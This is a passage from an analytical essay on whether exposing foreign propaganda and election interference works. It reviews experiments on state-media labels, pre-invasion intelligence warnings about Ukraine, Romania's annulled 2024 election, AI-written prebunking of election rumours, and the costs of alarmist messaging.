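Dates can sometimes rule out copying. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts. The operators of the Social Research Center, which OpenAI exposed in October, can't have got the idea from the August report because they were already active in March and May, even though the center looks like an imitation of the institute.

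Proof of copying would have to come from the operators' own records. The Social Design Agency's staff read about themselves and even translated the coverage into Russian, but Rid describes them using it as marketing, not as a source of new methods. AI companies may hold better evidence. If an operator pasted a threat report into a chatbot and asked for a plan based on it, the company's logs would contain the request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could search for such requests and publish how many they found without revealing anything that would help other operators.

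## Warning the public about foreign propaganda and election interference

Experiments can show whether exposure makes the public harder to fool, which records of what operators did afterward can't. Many experiments on foreign propaganda test the effect of simply telling people that a government funds what they are watching or reading. Several used RT, formerly Russia Today, a television network that the Russian government founded in 2005.

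### Labels on Russian state media

YouTube started labelling state-funded channels in 2018, and Facebook and Twitter followed in 2020. The labels identify who funds an outlet but don't indicate whether its stories are true. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, tested YouTube's version on 580 Americans in April 2020 and 1,275 in July. A control group watched a film about birdwatching, and everyone else watched an RT video dismissing reports of Russian interference in American elections. The RT video appeared with no label, with YouTube's own label below it ("RT is funded in whole or in part by the Russian government"), or with the same words on screen for ten seconds before and after it.

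In April, YouTube's funding label was grey, and people who saw it were no more likely than others to know who funded RT. By July, YouTube had made the label blue, and more people understood what it said. The July video accused elite media of inventing stories about Russia. The table shows how the video changed trust in outlets such as CNN and NBC, compared with the control group.

| Version of the July video | Knew RT was state-funded | Trust in mainstream media |
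|---|---|---|
| No label | About 41% | Fell by 5% |
| YouTube's label below the video | 51% | Fell by less (p = 0.08) |
| Label on screen before and after | 64% | No detectable fall |

The result for YouTube's own label is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If the groups were about equal in size, the reported p-values imply that the label removed only between a tenth and a third of the video's effect. The experiment was too small to distinguish such a reduction from chance. The on-screen label worked better, but the researchers designed it themselves.

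Carter and Carter (2021), in *Questioning More*, found that exposure to RT raised Americans' support for giving up their country's role as a cooperative global leader by 10 to 20 percentage points. The effect persisted when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government finances RT.

Two other studies had similar results. In *Demonizing the enemy*, Fisher (2020) found that an RT article criticising the Ukrainian government lowered Americans' opinion of Ukraine whether or not they knew the source. *Foreign Anti-Mainstream Propaganda and Democratic Publics* (Mader, Marinov and Schoen, 2022) reports eight experiments within a survey of 2,303 German voters, in which naming Russia as the source of a pro-Kremlin argument was not generally an effective countermeasure.

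### Whether visibility explains the difference

People can't respond to a label they haven't noticed, and platforms have made some labels very easy to miss. Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, copied the small grey tags that Twitter used in 2022. They showed 2,555 Americans 16 tweets, six of them attributed to *Global Times*, a Chinese state outlet that few Americans know. The tags had no detectable effect on belief in the outlet's false tweets (a rise of 0.03 on a four-point scale, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.09). A larger, blue fact-check label directly below the tweet reduced belief by 0.19.

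Only 15% to 31% of the people who saw a state media tag correctly remembered it, and 11% of the control group remembered one that wasn't there. For the fact-check label, the figures were 52% and 3%. Betzer and colleagues therefore blame the tag's design.

Their own figures suggest that design only partly explains the result. If a state media tag had influenced each person who noticed it as much as the fact-check label did, belief in the false tweets would have fallen by about 0.05 points on average, which is more than the interval allows. The calculation is rough because people can notice a tag and forget it. But it fits the results from Fisher and from Mader and colleagues, who varied whether people knew the source and found that knowing it gave little protection.

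Some people may also take the tag as a mark of quality rather than a warning. A third of the participants reported at least moderate trust in state-affiliated media. Among them, tags naming China or Serbia raised belief in false tweets by about 0.12 points. Betzer and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

The subject of the propaganda may matter more than the label's colour. Mader and colleagues expected people to see foreign governments as having a legitimate interest in foreign policy but not in another country's domestic affairs. This distinction would fit the contrast between the two RT studies, because Nassetta and Gross's video attacked the American media, while Carter and Carter measured views on America's role in the world. But in the German experiments, naming the source made only a modest difference overall.

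Alternatively, a label may help when the funder's motive bears directly on the claim. Suppose an umbrella manufacturer pays for two articles in the desert town's newspaper. One predicts a rainy decade, and the other accurately reports that the town's well is polluted. Knowing who paid gives readers a good reason to doubt the forecast, but not the report about the well. Similarly, Russia has an obvious interest in denying its own interference, whereas a report of human rights violations in Ukraine may be true even if RT publishes it.

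Labels seem to do more to limit how far propaganda spreads. The Jerusalem Post's *Labeling Facebook accounts as state media results in reduced engagement* describes research which found that users shared labelled posts from Chinese and Russian state-controlled pages 34% less, and liked them 46% less, after Facebook introduced the labels. Other changes that summer could account for some of the drop. In the randomised trial reported in *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark*, labelling the source made some groups less willing to "like" Russian propaganda. People who believe a post but decide not to share it have not resisted it, though their decision may keep their friends from seeing it.

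A government can also avoid labels by relying on people who don't officially work for it. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Chinese state media made viewers less favourable to China, but videos by pro-China influencers made them more favourable. Before agreeing to take part, everyone had learned that they might see content from the Chinese government. This general warning did not stop the influencers from persuading people, but the study had no unwarned group, so we can't tell whether the warning made them less persuasive.

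### Intelligence on Russian pretexts in Ukraine

Labels deal with propaganda that people are already watching, but before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and Britain tried to expose deceptions before they happened. Dylan and Maguire (2022) describe in *The Ukraine War* how the two governments, which normally use intelligence in secret, used it extensively in public to influence audiences abroad.

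The warnings became more specific as the invasion approached. In December 2021 American officials described plans for an offensive with about 175,000 troops. In January Britain's Foreign Office accused Vladimir Putin of wanting to install a pro-Moscow government in Kyiv. On 3 February American officials said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for war. RAND, an American research organisation, calls the exposure of a planned fake attack a "prebunk".

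The officials outlined the alleged plot but gave no evidence for it, and when reporters asked for proof, they said that releasing it could reveal their sources. The outline alone was nearly useless to other propagandists, since faked attacks are an old trick. The Russian government could have learned that someone was reading its plans, which was more valuable. Because the officials withheld their evidence, the public had to take the warning on trust.

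A specialist interviewed in Kiowa County Press thinks the disclosure stopped Russia from using a faked attack as a pretext for invading. ABC13's *Preemptive, public US strikes winning intelligence war with Russia* quotes an expert who expects people to remember the early stages of the conflict as a success in information warfare. Both may be right, but Russia could have dropped the video for unrelated reasons, and it invaded anyway. Because no convincing fake appeared, the episode does not show that people would have seen through one.

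The warnings' effect on public belief is also hard to measure. They were worldwide news, so no comparable group of people missed them, and within weeks everyone could see the invasion itself, so a poll showing that most people later blamed Russia would reveal little about the warnings. *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* states that research has shown such disclosures can counter disinformation, and that these warnings significantly influenced public discourse. But a change in public discourse does not show whether people would reject a fake.

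Not all governments found the warnings convincing at the time. France's military intelligence agency failed to anticipate the invasion, and in January President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging Ukraine's economy. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner conclude in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* that intelligence gives a large advantage only if its recipients value and use it.

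The invasion probably made the two governments' later warnings more believable, because their main prediction came true. Officials can't gain trust as easily by warning about a fake video, because if the warning works and the plotters give up, the public never sees the video and may conclude that the officials invented it.

In February 2022, researchers could have tested how the American warning affected audiences by showing it to half of a sample, then showing everyone either a staged attack or footage of a real one. If the warned group had doubted the real footage as much as the staged attack, the disclosure would have had the same problem as general warnings about deepfakes, which can make people distrust real videos.

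### Romania's declassified files

Romania's government disclosed a suspected influence campaign only after people had voted. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in earlier polls, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified files from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. They described paid influencers, a user who had given $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu, and about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the final two weeks before the vote. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

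The files contained more detail than the American and British statements, including dates, numbers of accounts and sums of money. But they were summaries, without the data outsiders would need to check them. They suggested a foreign state was involved but did not prove that Russia had run the campaign. Later that month the investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream Romanian party, had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns, which ended up promoting Georgescu. This report gave an argument to voters who suspected the authorities of exaggerating.

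In early 2025, before the authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, polls put him at around 40%. Those polls don't establish that the files drove voters towards him, because the annulment two days after their release gave his supporters a serious grievance of its own, and he had also become far better known. The defeat of another nationalist, George Simion, in May 2025 doesn't show that Romanians had learned to resist manipulation on TikTok either. Separating the effects would have required a survey, before the court ruled, of people who had and hadn't read the files.

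The files would have taught other manipulators little, because paying influencers is ordinary advertising. A greater danger is that a government could copy the disclosure, citing secret evidence of foreign support to discredit a genuine opponent, much as politicians can call a real video fake.

### AI-written prebunking of election rumours

Official disclosures are hard to evaluate because nobody assigns them at random. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned a different kind of warning during the 2024 American election. Their warnings refuted particular rumours before people read them, rather than revealing who was behind a campaign.

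Between 24 October and 4 November, 5,432 registered voters took part. Some received prebunking written by GPT-4o about either voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, and the rest received AI-written material on related subjects, such as how to plan a vote. About nine in ten talked with a chatbot, and the others read an article. Everyone then read two published articles promoting rumours, such as a claim that thousands of dead people were still on New Mexico's voter rolls. After the election, 4,385 voters answered the questions again.

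The table shows the effects of prebunking on scales from 0 to 10, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Straight after reading the rumours | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours covered | −0.32 (−0.43 to −0.21) | −0.20 (−0.35 to −0.05) |
| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.48 (−0.65 to −0.31) | −0.44 (−0.71 to −0.16) |
| Confidence in the national election | +0.16 (0.09 to 0.24) | +0.08 (−0.06 to 0.21) |

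The effects on belief are small but matter in context. Reading the rumours raised belief in them by about 0.19 points among people without prebunking, while belief fell by 0.13 points among those who had received it. The prebunked voters resisted real misinformation, which is better evidence than being able to name a technique in a quiz.

Oddly, prebunking worked at least as well on rumours it had not covered as on those it had. Linegar and colleagues take this as a sign of broader resistance. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot also used general facts about election security, which are evidence against both kinds of rumour. Participants had also just read persuasive articles on their assigned topic but not on the other one, which may have reduced the benefit for the assigned topic.

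The test included no accurate criticism of how officials run elections, so it can't measure discernment. Confidence in the election rose straight after the prebunking, which suggests that people hadn't simply become suspicious of everything, but they may have become too trusting. A better test would add a true report of a mistake in the voter rolls and check whether people believed it after the prebunking.

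The gain in election confidence was no longer statistically significant after the election, but the confidence interval includes all of the original gain. The researchers point to the "winner effect", in which people trust an election more when their side wins. After Donald Trump's victory, Republicans' confidence rose by about one point relative to other voters', several times the effect of prebunking. A shift that large could easily hide a small lasting benefit.

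Chatbots and articles reduced belief in rumours by similar amounts, but only 624 people were assigned an article, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. A related experiment with 4,293 voters also supports using articles, the cheaper format. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) reports that belief in a rumour rose by 0.43 points after people read a persuasive article, but fell slightly if they had first read an AI-written prebunking article. A smaller effect remained a week later.

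That team has also released a working demonstration that drafts prebunking articles from trusted facts. A dishonest campaign might use a similar tool to "prebunk" a true scandal before it breaks. But anyone can already ask an ordinary chatbot for such an article, so the tool probably adds little.

### The cost of alarm

Warnings about interference can also damage trust in elections and the media, which is often the aim of the foreign campaign. In a US study, *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) found that alarming messages about disinformation can make people less satisfied with democracy and more willing to support restrictions on speech. Supporting restrictions is not necessarily a mistake, but that support is a poor basis for policy if it results from an exaggerated warning.

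In the July experiment, Nassetta and Gross found that even their plain on-screen funding label made people more concerned that made-up news could affect an election. YouTube's own label reduced trust in news from social media and from outlets people don't often see. Some of that caution may be sensible, but it would also hurt an honest local newspaper that readers had never heard of.

An opinion column in the libertarian magazine Reason (2023) argues that panic about fake foreign accounts has been more worrisome than the accounts themselves. The column doesn't measure the panic's effects, but its view of the accounts has some support. Incerti and colleagues cite a study that found exposure to the Russian operation on Twitter during the 2016 election had no discernible effect on people's attitudes or behaviour. However, their own results for pro-China influencers show that other campaigns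 can be more persuasive.

Even slight alarm can cancel out the benefit of exposing a weak campaign. Suppose a foreign operation reaches 1% of voters and lowers their trust in the election by 5 points out of 100, an average loss of 0.05 points across the electorate. If half of all voters hear an alarming report about the operation and their trust falls by 0.1 points, the report also causes an average loss of 0.05 points. Exposing the operation would then bring no net benefit, even if it undid all the original harm.

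Journalists and officials can reduce this loss of trust by reporting how many people a campaign reached and whether there is evidence that it changed votes. That would also make the story less useful to operators who collect press cuttings to impress their clients. But none of these studies compared a measured report of a real campaign with an alarming one, so it is uncertain how much trust the extra context would preserve.
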